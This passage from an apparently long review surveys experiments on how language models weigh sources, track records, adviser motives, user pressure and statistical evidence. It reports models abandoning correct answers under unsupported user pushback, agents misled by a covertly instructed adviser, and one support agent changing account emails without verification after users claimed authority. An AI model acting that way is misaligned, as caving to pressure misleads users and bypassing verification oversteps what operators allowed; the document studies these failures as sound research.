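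Newer models can also be biased against a whole genre of news. Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, tested four models on real and fake news stories. DeepSeek-V3.2's rate of wrongly flagging real stories as fake was 10.1 percentage points higher for entertainment than for hard news, and GPT-5.2's was 8.8 points higher. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash showed no comparable gap. Telling DeepSeek-V3.2 that it was a fact-checker of entertainment news roughly halved its false alarms without detectably reducing how many fakes it caught, but the same change hardly helped GPT-5.2.

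### Human experts, algorithms and AI authors

None of these experiments gave the model a source's track record. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, compared models' trust ratings for a label with their response to a track record that contradicted those ratings. In mid-2024 they asked eight models to rate their trust in a human expert and an algorithm for 27 tasks, such as diagnosing a disease or recommending a film. All eight rated the human higher on average, by 5 to 31 points on a 100-point scale.

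They then showed the models ten past predictions from the human and ten from the algorithm, along with the actual outcomes, and asked which predictor to bet $100 on for the next case. One predictor had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The human was the better predictor in half of the trials, and the algorithm was in the rest. Bo and colleagues repeated the experiment in January 2026 with versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Llama 4. The percentages below come from the statistical models they fitted to the bets, and show how often a language model would pick the better predictor on a typical task.

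| Language models | Human has the better record | Algorithm has the better record |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller, 2024 | 31% | 78% |
| Larger, 2024 | 68% | 97% |
| Smaller, 2026 | 93% | 98% |
| Larger, 2026 | 96% | Over 99% |

The gap between the columns measures the effect of the label, since the records were equally good in both. When Bo and colleagues called both predictors algorithms and gave them neutral names, the models showed no consistent preference. The label "algorithm" therefore outweighed a clear record in the 2024 models, and the smaller ones usually chose the worse predictor when the better one was human. By 2026 the models nearly always chose the predictor with the better record, and the remaining preference for algorithms was too small to distinguish confidently from chance.

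Bo and colleagues describe the 2024 results as inconsistent because the models stated more trust in humans but bet on algorithms. Those two responses can be consistent, since someone may expect cardiologists to be better than algorithms in general and still bet on a particular algorithm with a better record. The models' mistake was to bet on algorithms with worse records. The stated ratings changed too. In 2026 the average gap between ratings of humans and algorithms was close to zero, and the models rated the algorithm higher more often than the human. Results from older models, including those in Schuster's experiment, may therefore not hold for newer ones.

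The label can also change how far a model agrees with an argument. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) had models rate their agreement with texts that either named no author or were attributed to a particular AI model or to a person from China, France or the United States. The models' ratings of texts on international politics shifted with the stated nationality. In some comparisons, Mistral agreed more with texts labelled as its own, while Grok 2 agreed less with those labelled as its own. An author's identity matters much less when the text contains the whole argument than when it relies on facts that the reader can't check.

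In a smaller test, Schuster and colleagues labelled one source "User" and the other "AI Assistant". Larger models tended to choose the user's fact and smaller models the assistant's, but the Gemma models always chose the user's. These labels are also the names of the roles in a chatbot conversation, so the preference may partly reflect the models' training to serve users.

### When a ranking by type is good judgement

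A source's type is useful evidence when the reader doesn't know the source's track record, and for many official facts it is a good reason to rank agencies above anonymous accounts. Schuster and colleagues regard trust in institutions as generally good. They also note that private interests can capture institutions, and that members of marginalised groups are sometimes more credible about their own situation than official sources are.

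The models' ranking of government sources may also reflect the agencies' access to records, not only respect for government. The experiment matched agencies to subjects, so a civil registry supplied facts about people. A registry plausibly holds the original record of Sarah Kim's birth, so it is reasonable to prefer it on that question. It has no such advantage on her political affiliation, another field in the same table. A model that judged access would favour the registry much more on her birth than on her affiliation, while a model applying a fixed ranking would favour it equally on both. The reported averages combine all the fields, so they can't be used to distinguish the two. The preference for popular sources is harder to defend, since circulation and follower counts measure audience size and are weak evidence of accuracy.

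Ranking sources by type becomes stereotyping when evidence about an individual source doesn't change its rank. Suppose that agencies are right 90% of the time on some yes-or-no question, that social media users are right 60% of the time, and that their errors are independent. If an agency and a user disagree and neither answer was more likely beforehand, the odds that the agency is right are 9 ÷ 1.5, or 6 to 1, a probability of 86%. The reader then learns that this agency was right in only 5 of 20 verified cases. If the reader gives the general expectation about agencies the weight of ten imagined cases, nine of them correct, the agency's estimated reliability becomes 14 out of 30, or 47%. The probability that the agency is right in this disagreement falls to about 37%, so the reader should now side with the user. Schuster's prompts never included such a record, so they show which types of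 source the models favoured by default, but not how easily evidence about a particular source would change that.

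## Experiments on a speaker's record and motives

Zhang and colleagues gave 13 models a record of each source's past accuracy and measured how much these records changed the models' answers. Their benchmark has 500 invented scenarios about small matters of fact, such as where an object is stored or which version of a file is current. The scenarios are written as emails, logs, group chats and other everyday texts. Each model answered 48 requests about every scenario, or 24,000 in all.

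| Group of tests | Requests per scenario | What the requests measure |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 28 | Whether the model can state the initial facts, the origin of each message and each source's record |
| Combined evidence | 8 | How the sources' records, the clarity of the evidence and its independence affect the choice when two reports agree |
| History swap | 2 | How exchanging two sources' records affects the choice when their reports conflict |
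| Competing features | 8 | The effects of event time, paragraph order, repetition and extra messengers |
| Verified outcome | 2 | Whether the model follows a trusted record that settles the question |

### One history swap

The reference binder example discussed earlier comes from this benchmark. A trusted record gives the binder's location at 10:00. At 13:00, two reports arrive about where it was at 12:00. Observer 1 reports that it was in the upper cabinet, and Observer 2 reports that it was in the lower one. Each observer made a separate record, and both records show only part of the binder's label, so neither observer has clearer evidence. In one version of the prompt, Observer 1 has the better history (7 of 8 against 4 of 8), and the other version swaps the two histories. The model must choose which cabinet the evidence better supports as the binder's location at 14:00 and reply with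 a single letter.

The better observer's report multiplies the odds of the cabinet it names by 4, so with no other evidence, the swap should always reverse a forced choice. A consistent reasoner would switch even if the histories were so similar that the swap moved the probability only from 51% to 49%. The ideal effect of the swap across many such scenarios is therefore 100 percentage points.

This ideal may not hold if the 10:00 record makes a reader more than 80% sure of one cabinet before the reports arrive, because a report that multiplies the odds by 4 then can't change the choice. The incomplete labels weaken both reports, so a slightly less confident reader might also keep the same answer. Ignoring the swap in one scenario is therefore not necessarily a mistake, but a model would have to make the same strong assumption about the record in nearly every scenario to justify a total effect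 near zero.

### Recognition without influence

The results below come from the 300 most closely matched scenarios. The last four columns give changes in the models' choices, in percentage points. In the text order column, a positive figure means the model favoured whatever came first, and a negative figure means it favoured whatever came last.

| Model | Recognised the better source | History swap | Independence | Event time | Text order |
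|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 | 44.2 | −8.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 | 68.2 | −13.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 | 25.3 | −2.3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 26.9 | 87.0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 | 99.8 | −0.2 |

All five models could nearly always identify which observer had the better record. Swapping the observers' records changed GPT-6 Sol's choice in every scenario and Qwen3.8-27B's in none. Strong reliance on the trusted 10:00 record doesn't fully explain Qwen3.8-27B's result, because the model sometimes accepted newer reports over that record. It chose the reported location 44.2 points more often when the reports described 12:00 instead of 08:00.

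The comparison between these two models isn't quite even. Zhang and colleagues ran the Qwen models with step-by-step reasoning switched off and the commercial models with their providers' normal settings, so some of the commercial models may have reasoned before answering. Ranking two records is also easier than reading them exactly. In a follow-up test, Qwen3.8-27B gave the correct totals for both observers only 36.2% of the time.

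Text order should have no effect, because every report states its time. No single effect size is correct for independence or event time. In the independence tests, two observers with equal records both contradict the 10:00 record, and their reports come either from two original records or from one. For a reader who starts out 70% sure that the binder hasn't moved, one report from an observer who is right 80% of the time raises the probability of the new location from 30% to 63%, and a second independent report raises it to 87%. The reader chooses the new location in both cases, so independence doesn't change the choice. For a reader who starts out 90% sure that the binder hasn't moved, the probability of the new location is only 31% after one report but 64% after two independent reports, so independence changes the choice.

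There is still an upper limit. In half of these tests both observers were right in only 4 of 8 earlier cases. If a mistaken observer always names the other cabinet, their reports are worth nothing, however many there are. Independence should then matter in at most half of the tests, for an effect of no more than 50 points. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 exceeded this, so they must sometimes have been persuaded by agreement between observers who did no better than chance. (If mistakes could name any of several places, such agreement would be worth something.)

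For event time, a report about 08:00 is older than the trusted record, so it should count for little. How much a report about 12:00 should count depends on how often binders move and how good the observer is. An effect of 87 points may therefore be as reasonable as one of 25.

Shapira and colleagues also gave models a source's record, but stated it as the percentage of earlier questions the source had answered correctly. They added a false claim from that source to exam questions that the models could otherwise answer. GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 followed the claim more often as the percentage rose. These newer models do respond to records, at least when the prompt gives the record as a single number next to the claim.

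### Restating the facts and adding a rule

Zhang and colleagues tested whether they could get three Qwen models to use a speaker's neglected record by adding text just before the final question in all 500 scenarios. One addition restated the relevant facts in prose, and another arranged the same facts by source in a structured record. A third combined the structured record with a rule to consider each source's past reliability, the quality and independence of the evidence, and the time of the events. The rule never indicated which answer to choose. The table shows the history-swap effect in percentage points.

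| Text added | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Irrelevant text | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Facts restated in prose | 0.2 | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| Structured record | 0.2 | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| Structured record and rule | 0.6 | 64.4 | 65.0 |

Restating the facts helped the two larger models, and the rule helped them much more. Arranging the facts by source did not clearly change how much the histories counted. The larger models evidently had the information and could use it, but often didn't unless the prompt stated that it mattered. Even with the rule, they were still about 35 points short of a full reversal.

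The smallest model hardly responded to the histories under any condition, but the rule made it more sensitive to whether a second message came from a separate observation or the same one. This difference shifted its choices by 58.2 points with the rule, compared with 36.2 with the structured record alone. But the rule reduced Qwen3.5-27B's sensitivity to event time from 82.3 to 70.5 points.

Zhang and colleagues didn't test the rule on Qwen3.8-27B, the model with the widest gap between recognition and influence. In a smaller experiment, they added only the observers' exact totals to its prompts, and the history-swap effect stayed at zero. The same addition raised the effect to 21.7 points in Qwen3.5-27B.

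### Advisers with something to gain

A source that has been accurate in the past may still have a reason to mislead. In 2010 the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber and colleagues used the term epistemic vigilance for the ways people avoid being misinformed by others. A vigilant listener considers whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning, and whether the message fits what the listener already knows. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues stress in *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) that vigilance differs from distrust, because a vigilant listener accepts claims that survive scrutiny.

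*Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on whether models take a speaker's motives into account. In the first, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet looked at noisy pictures of blue and yellow circles and estimated how many more there were of one colour. Each then saw a number from another player who had an easier version of the picture. The prompt described the number either as advice or as the player's real answer, secretly observed. Both models moved their estimates further towards the observed answer than towards the advice, and further when the players shared a reward than when they competed for it. People show both patterns in the same game. But when the models reasoned in writing first, they usually moved more than 60% of the way to the other player's number, while people moved about a third of the way.

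The second experiment required finer judgements. Sixteen speakers each recommended an option in finance, real estate or medicine. They combined four degrees of closeness to the listener with four sizes of reward for making the recommendation. As a standard, Wu and colleagues used a model from psychology in which the speaker values an outcome as

*b* × listener's gain + (1 − *b*) × speaker's gain

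where *b* is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 for pure self-interest to 1 for pure altruism.

Suppose a bad investment would lose the listener 10 points and earn the speaker a commission worth 5. For a friend with a benevolence of 0.8, recommending it has a value of 0.8 × −10 + 0.2 × 5 = −7, so the friend wouldn't recommend it. For a stranger with a benevolence of 0.2, the value is +2, so the stranger would. This makes the friend's recommendation good evidence and the stranger's nearly worthless. Without the commission, the stranger's value falls to −2, and the stranger's recommendation becomes informative. The full model replaces these firm decisions with probabilities, and the listener infers the option's quality from the recommendation.

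In separate conversations, each language model rated the speakers' trustworthiness, their incentives and the quality of the recommended option. Wu and colleagues then used the psychological model to predict each language model's quality ratings from its own ratings of trust and incentives. The correlation between the predicted and actual quality ratings was 0.91 for GPT-4o, between 0.79 and 0.88 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3-70B, and between 0.29 and 0.61 for three small models.

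Models trained to reason at length did worse than GPT-4o, with o1 at 0.71 and DeepSeek-R1 at 0.33. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.79 when the speaker addressed it directly but −0.14 when it was advising a user who had received the recommendation. These correlations measure consistency between a model's own ratings. A model could trust every speaker far too much and still score high if it ranked them correctly.

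### From vignettes to realistic tasks

In the third experiment, Wu and colleagues used transcripts of 300 real sponsorship messages from YouTube videos, with the brand names removed. They asked three of the same models to rate the channel's trustworthiness, how much it gained from the deal, and the product's quality. The correlations now ranged from −0.01 to 0.19. A reminder to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the highest to 0.31. With this reminder, the models were generally more consistent on short transcripts than on long ones, which suggests the extra material distracted them.

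Part of the fall may come from the data, though. The 16 invented speakers ranged widely in closeness and reward, while every YouTube channel had a paid sponsor. When motives vary less, they can explain less of the variation in the ratings. The transcripts also describe the products, which may justify different ratings for two equally well-sponsored products.

Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, measured the consequences of bad advice directly. They gave six newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.8, three kinds of task built largely from real material: finding a safe download among sites that spread viruses, choosing the best online listing while avoiding a scam, and picking the code change that fixes a security flaw. Another model, GPT-5, had the correct solution and sent suggestions at each step. Its instructions, which the acting model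 couldn't see, were either to help or to mislead.

Misleading advice lowered the success rate by 40.6 points on average, and helpful advice raised it by 19.9. Models that did better without advice were not reliably better at resisting bad advice. Yet when Robinson and colleagues asked the models to rate the suggested actions from −1 to 1, misleading suggestions averaged −0.47 and helpful ones 0.54. As in the binder scenarios, the models could recognise a difference, but it influenced their choices too little. There were only 4 download tasks and 10 of each of the other kinds, so the figures for individual models are rough.

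They then tried two safeguards, a warning that the advice might be manipulative and a program they call a vigilance harness. The harness has the model rate the suggested action without seeing the adviser's arguments, and choose its own action without seeing the suggestion. The harness then updates a trust score for the adviser and follows the suggestion only if that score exceeds the model's usual success rate. The success rates below combine the averages that Robinson and colleagues report. Without any advice, the models succeeded about 71% of the time.

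| Safeguard | Success with misleading advice | Success with helpful advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 91% |
| Warning | 49% | 76% |
| Vigilance harness | 67% | 74% |

With the harness, both results are close to 71%, as they would be if the models mostly ignored the adviser. The settings explain this, because trust starts at 0.5 and a single favourable rating *v* raises it only to 0.5 + *v*²/4. A model that succeeds 70% of the time without help would therefore follow a first suggestion only if it rated the action above about 0.89. The shopping and code tasks involve one decision, so the adviser cannot earn more trust. The harness protects models well from a bad adviser, but at these settings they lose most of the benefit of a good one.

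### Corrections and pressure

A user who says "that's wrong" may be correcting a real mistake or trying to talk the model out of a right answer. Basta and colleagues tested seven models on questions that each model answered consistently, some correctly and some incorrectly. The user then demanded a wrong answer if the model had been right, and the right answer if it had been wrong. The user might claim expertise, cite a textbook or repeat the demand, but never gave an argument, so the models could tell the two cases apart only by checking the question again.

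To separate good judgement from stubbornness, Basta and colleagues used a measure from signal detection theory:

*d′* = *z*(share of valid corrections accepted) − *z*(share of false ones accepted)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. A model that accepts 90% of valid corrections and 50% of false ones has a *d′* of 1.28. So does a model that accepts 50% of valid corrections and 10% of false ones, although it accepts far fewer corrections of both kinds.

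GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna Pro scored between 1.5 and 1.8 and gave up a correct answer in at most 25% of conversations. The other five models accepted at least 79% of valid corrections, but also between 53% and 100% of false ones. Llama 3.3 70B conceded almost every time. Citing a textbook made five of the seven models more likely to concede and four of them worse at telling valid corrections from false ones. The textbooks were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong, so the citations should, if anything, have helped the models tell the two apart.

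Telling models to change an answer only for reasons that survive a second check mostly made them less likely to change their answers. When the user claimed authority, this instruction cut Llama's acceptance of false corrections from 97% to 11%, but it also cut acceptance of valid ones from 99% to 38%. Shapira and colleagues found a similar trade-off. Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggested answer 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But when the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, Opus 5 adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Instructions against sycophancy also made models less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources, even though the instructions mentioned only the user.

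Shapira and colleagues also tested whether models agree with users to please them. They told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both cases, so the models seem to have given it too much weight as evidence. When a user and a more credible source supported different wrong answers, the models that changed their answer usually sided with the source.

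Models distinguish to some extent between evidence and bare assertion. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, gave four small open-weight models a passage that supported the correct answer after they had answered wrongly. The models corrected between 54% and 64% of their mistakes when the passage was introduced as a reference note, and between 40% and 56% when the user presented it as a personal opinion. Some discount for the user's opinion is reasonable, since a reference work is usually more reliable than an unknown user. The same models gave up between 17% and 74% of their correct answers when the user merely suggested a wrong one and asked if they were sure.

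The limit a tester sets on reply length can determine whether such questioning appears harmful. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, challenged small models with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and gave no evidence. With replies limited to 96 tokens, Qwen3-4B corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8.4% of its right ones. Its accuracy fell by 1.3 points, a change too small to distinguish from chance. With 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2% and abandoned 13.6%, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points.

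Whether a challenge improves a model's overall accuracy also depends on how often the model was right before it. If *c* is the share of wrong answers the model corrects and *k* is the share of right answers it abandons, accuracy rises only if it started below *c* ÷ (*c* + *k*). For Qwen3-4B with long replies, this threshold is 0.432 ÷ 0.568, or 76%. The model started at 66%, so the challenge raised its accuracy. At the same rates, a model that started at 90% would have lost accuracy.

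A model that gives in to users in a quiz won't necessarily do so when it acts as an agent. Basta and colleagues also had the seven models act as customer-support agents, which were allowed to change an account's email address only after the system had verified the user. Five of the models never made an unauthorised change in 960 conversations each. One of these was Llama, which had abandoned nearly every correct answer in the quiz. Ministral 3B broke the rule in 58 of 672 conversations, 45 of them after the user claimed authority. The support agents had a written policy and a system message that settled whether the user was verified, whereas in the quiz the models could check the user's claim only against their own knowledge.

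## Experiments on the quality of the evidence itself

A source can also support its claim with data, references or an account of its method. A reader can then judge the evidence without knowing the source's record. Several experiments test whether language models judge the evidence itself or respond mainly to how it sounds.

### Relevance and references

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) ran an early test with real web pages in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* They had GPT-4 write contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and searched Google for pages on both sides. Five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, read one extract for "yes" and one for "no" and answered using only those two extracts. An extract's win rate was the share of its pairings in which the model gave the answer the extract supported.

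Wan and colleagues then used a language model to edit the extracts. Adding scientific references or making the tone more neutral left the win rate about the same or lowered it, compared with a control edit that added only "Thanks for reading!" Adding an opening sentence to state that the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially. The researchers concluded that models relied too much on relevance and largely ignored features that people use to judge credibility.

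Judging a page by its relevance is partly sensible, since a page that addresses the question directly usually contains more evidence about it. But the added opening sentence contained no evidence, so it shouldn't have changed the answers. The added references didn't reflect any new research either, so the models may have been right to ignore them.

In a later paper, *MillStone*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) object that the wording of Wan and colleagues' questions could steer the answers. They asked nine models neutrally worded questions on 107 controversial issues and gave them arguments from Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website. The arguments changed the models' positions on many issues. Because all the arguments came from authoritative sources, the experiment doesn't show whether the models would have resisted poor ones. Relevance still matters in deployed systems. In *What Drives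 AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) report that matching users' questions was the only feature of a page's content reliably linked to how often AI search engines cited it.

Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, found that references can have a large effect. They gave seven models true and false claims with a real citation, an invented one or none. An invented citation on a true claim raised every model's error rate, by 3 to 22 percentage points. On false claims, it lowered the error rates of Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini. These three models therefore seem to have become more likely to reject any claim with an invented citation. Half of the citations came from a different field than the claim, which may have contributed to this. The cited journal's prestige had almost no effect.

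### One analyst against three other sources

Pradhan and Goley varied the quality of the evidence more precisely. They tested Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B Think in over a million trials. Each model read a workplace chat in which four sources estimated the same quantity, then gave its own estimate. In the venture capital chats, the quantity was a company's customer retention; in marketing, it was the return on an advertising campaign; and in public health, it was the prevalence of a disease. The sources were a senior colleague, an outside institution, an analyst and a third party such as a customer. In the main comparison, the analyst disagreed with the other three.

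Only the analyst's message changed between versions of a thread. It contained an estimate alone, an estimate with a suitable method, or an estimate with that method and either valid or impossible statistics. In one venture capital thread, the analyst had studied 2,400 accounts and put retention at 75%. The valid version gave a 95% confidence interval (a range that allows for sampling error) of 72% to 78%, and the impossible version gave 74.97% to 75.03%. With 2,400 accounts, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 2,400), or about 0.9 percentage points, so the interval should extend about 1.7 points either way. The narrower interval would require about 8 million accounts.

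On the Source Preference Index, 0 means a model's estimate matches the average of the other sources and 1 means it matches the analyst's. The six models averaged about 0.11 when the analyst gave only an estimate, 0.56 when the analyst also gave a method and valid statistics, and 0.51 when the statistics were impossible. Pradhan and Goley calculate that adding impossible statistics to the method increased the analyst's influence by about 74% as much as adding valid ones. This implies an index of about 0.39 for the method alone, so most of the analyst's influence came from the method, which was sound in both versions.

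When the analyst described an unsuitable method in impressive jargon, the message influenced the models little more than a bare estimate did, so the models were not simply responding to technical language. Hints that a source had a personal stake moved the index by only about 0.02 on average, though many were indirect, such as the analyst mentioning that they had brought in the deal.

The analyst's advantage persisted when Pradhan and Goley asked only which source the models would rely on most, instead of asking for a number. The models chose the analyst in 76% to 100% of cases with impossible statistics, compared with 7% to 36% with a bare estimate.

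### Differences between fields

The results varied widely between the three fields. The table shows how often each model named the specific flaw when it reviewed the analyst's claim alone. It also shows the analyst's average share of the sources' combined influence, which would be 25% if the model weighted all four sources equally. The averages include cases in which some of the other sources agreed with the analyst.

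| | Venture capital | Marketing | Public health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named the flaw in the claim alone | 95–100% | 0–23% | 20–97% |
| Analyst's share, method alone | 42% | 64% | 65% |
| Analyst's share, valid statistics | 60% | 77% | 74% |
| Analyst's share, impossible statistics | 47% | 79% | 79% |

In venture capital, the impossible interval added only about 30% as much influence as the valid one, and for Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.4 it added almost none. When asked for the most credible source, Opus chose the analyst 94% of the time with the method alone, but only 52% with the impossible interval. Recognizing the flaw therefore did influence some answers when it was easy to see.

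In marketing, the models mostly failed to recognise the flaw. The analyst compared 14 regions and reported a *p*-value of 0.00003, meaning that chance alone would produce a result this strong 3 times in 100,000. There are 3,432 ways to divide 14 regions into two groups of seven, so a test that compares the actual division with all the others can't give a *p*-value below 1 ÷ 3,432, or about 0.0003. Missing the flaw was partly excusable, because the analyst's message didn't mention this test and other tests have no such limit.

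The public health case provides better evidence that models can recognize a flawed statistic and still be swayed by it. The analyst reported a correlation of 0.97, which five of the six models identified as too high at least 75% of the time when they saw the claim alone. In the thread, the analyst had more influence with this figure than with the valid figure of 0.71. However, it is too strong to call a correlation of 0.97 "impossible". Pradhan and Goley estimate that measurement error limits such correlations to about 0.75, but they also cite published values of up to 0.87.

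### When one figure looks wrong

Pradhan and Goley could examine written reasoning from five of the models. In venture capital, the models questioned the impossible interval in 12% to 29% of cases, depending on the model. In marketing and public health, no model questioned the statistic in more than 6.3% of cases. After questioning it, the models still endorsed the analyst in 48% to 77% of cases in venture capital, 84% to 96% in marketing and 32% to 96% in public health. In one case, Opus called the interval "extraordinarily narrow", then described the analyst's estimate as the most rigorous and adopted it exactly. These rates are approximate because a model classified which passages expressed doubt, and its classifications matched a human reader's only moderately well.

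Endorsing a source after questioning one of its figures can be reasonable. The analyst may have miscalculated the interval but estimated retention correctly, while the senior colleague offered only an impression. A reader who grades source and content separately, as intelligence officers do, can reject the interval without dismissing the analyst.

How much trust the analyst should lose depends on how much more often incompetent analysts make such mistakes than competent ones. Suppose 90% of analysts who describe a method like this are competent, and that competent analysts report an impossible interval 1% of the time and incompetent ones 10% of the time. The interval lowers the odds that this analyst is competent from 9:1 to 0.9:1, a probability of about 47%. The analyst's claims still deserve some weight, but much less than before. If both groups made the mistake equally often, it would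 be no reason to trust the analyst less.

On either assumption, an interval that the reader knows to be impossible shouldn't make the analyst more influential than no interval. The objection therefore justifies keeping some trust in the analyst, but not the extra influence that impossible statistics had on average. People can make a similar mistake. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who read evidence without source names sometimes took statistics as a sign that the source was respectable.

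### Warnings and explicit checks

Pradhan and Goley tried three additions to the instructions. Telling the models to evaluate all sources critically had little effect. Telling them to check that each source's statistics were consistent lowered the influence of both valid and impossible statistics in all six models. The third was a checklist of flaws to look for, including intervals too narrow for the sample. The table shows the Source Preference Index before and after the checklist.

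| Model | Impossible statistics | Valid statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 0.67 → 0.28 | 0.68 → 0.50 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 → 0.19 | 0.72 → 0.42 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.40 → 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 → 0.26 | 0.58 → 0.54 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 → 0.36 | 0.24 → 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0.65 → 0.70 | 0.71 → 0.81 |

Pradhan and Goley conclude that the warnings produced blanket scepticism, because the models that clearly lost trust in impossible statistics also lost trust in valid ones. That is a real drawback, but the checklist did help the models distinguish the two. The gap in trust widened in every model, from an average of 0.04 to 0.18. In ordinary use, though, nobody would know in advance which flaws to list.

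Asking a model to judge the evidence before using it may work better than giving it a warning. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 older models on "spin", language that makes a medical trial's results sound better than they were. It used 30 abstracts from cancer trials that had found no significant benefit in their main results, and versions that researchers had rewritten to remove the spin. The models rated each treatment's likely benefit from 0 to 10. Spin raised their ratings by an average of 3.38 points, compared with 0.71 for human experts in an earlier study.

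When the models first had to decide whether an abstract contained spin and then rate the treatment, the difference fell to 1.14 points. Telling them whether it contained spin reduced the difference only to 1.94. Both versions of an abstract described the same trial, so a smaller difference is a clearer improvement than a general loss of trust would be. But the rewritten versions sometimes included results that the originals omitted, which could justify part of the difference. The method also helped less on a second set of 150 abstracts from other medical fields.

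The system in *Kurate* (Vowels and Cummins, 2026) treats appraisal as a separate task. It grades the quality of published studies and links each judgement to a passage in the paper or a related document, such as the trial's registration. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 models rated cancer research papers much as experts did, but overlooked some contradictions and methodological concerns that the experts noticed.

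### Evidence from inside the models

Pradhan and Goley also looked for signs of these judgements inside Qwen and OLMo. As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on these numbers to tell two kinds of prompt apart. It scores 0.5 if it does no better than guessing and 1 if it separates the two kinds perfectly.

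Probes trained to distinguish suitable from unsuitable methods also worked in fields they hadn't been trained on, with average scores of 0.83 in Qwen and 0.92 in OLMo. They still worked after the researchers controlled for how much jargon the messages contained. Probes trained to distinguish valid from impossible statistics scored only 0.52 and 0.56 in new fields when the model read all four sources, but 0.87 and 0.88 when it read only the analyst's claim.

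Pradhan and Goley interpret this drop as suppression of the models' signal for invalid numbers, but the results support a narrower conclusion. The higher figures count a consistently wrong probe as a success because it still separates the two groups, and most probes transferred between public health and the other fields were consistently wrong. The models therefore had no general signal for invalid numbers even when they read a single claim. When OLMo read all four sources, a probe trained and tested within venture capital still scored 0.995, so information about the interval remained, though the probe may only have detected the interval's extra decimal places. A successful probe shows that information is present in a readable form, but the model may not use it, and information may also be present when a probe fails.

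Causal tracing tests whether part of a prompt affects the answer. Pradhan and Goley added random noise to the model's representation of the analyst's method and statistics, which changed the estimate. They then restored the original activations one layer at a time and measured how far the estimate returned to its original value. In Qwen, the pattern of recovery across layers was nearly the same for valid and impossible statistics, which suggests that both affect the answer through the same pathway.

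The effect almost disappeared when most of the other sources agreed with the analyst. This is partly unsurprising, since those sources support a similar estimate anyway. Causal tracing shows that the analyst's words influence the answer, which a probe can't do. But the researchers made the model answer without reasoning and measured only the first digit of its estimate, so the result doesn't show how a model uses the evidence when it reasons at length.

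### How far real results should move a model

Pradhan and Goley's threads have no correct estimate, so they can't show exactly how much weight the analyst deserved. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) used verified outcomes instead in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* They gave models biological hypotheses, such as that a drug increases the activity of a gene in a type of cancer cell, and up to 16 results from related experiments. The models stated a probability after each result, and the researchers compared these probabilities with the outcome of an experiment the models hadn't seen.

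Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol usually raised their probabilities after supporting results, lowered them after contrary ones and changed them little after inconclusive ones. But their forecasts scored no better than answering 50% every time, a fairly strong baseline because half of the hypotheses were true.

One problem was that the models overreacted to individual results. When a result led Qwen3-30B, an open model answering without reasoning, to multiply its odds on a hypothesis by 10, the actual odds had risen only about 1.35-fold. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also overreacted, but less.

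All the results appeared in a standard format, so differences in writing style can't explain these errors. The models also misjudged which results were relevant. In the drug experiments, they gave too little weight to results from other drugs that work the same way. Opus 5 gave more weight to broad summaries of gene activity than to specific measurements that biologists had ranked as more relevant.

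## Experiments with copied and related reports

Shao and colleagues compared language models' estimates with exact probabilities in the invented worlds described earlier, in which two sources each produce three reports that are 65% reliable. In 2,976 worlds, 744 at each of the four levels of dependence (0, 0.3, 0.6 and 1), Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna each estimated the probability that the hidden state was 1.

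Each world had four versions of the prompt. The raw prompt listed the six reports in order of arrival, each labeled with its source. The grouped prompt put the same reports under a heading for each source. The "count once" prompt kept all six reports but told the model to use only the earliest from each source. The last version added a note that copies contribute nothing, that other reports from the same source count according to the process described, and that the model should neither overcount nor undercount them.

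### Answers without any instruction

The table shows how the models answered the raw prompt. The last four columns give the average weight of three agreeing reports from one source, expressed as an equivalent number of independent reports.

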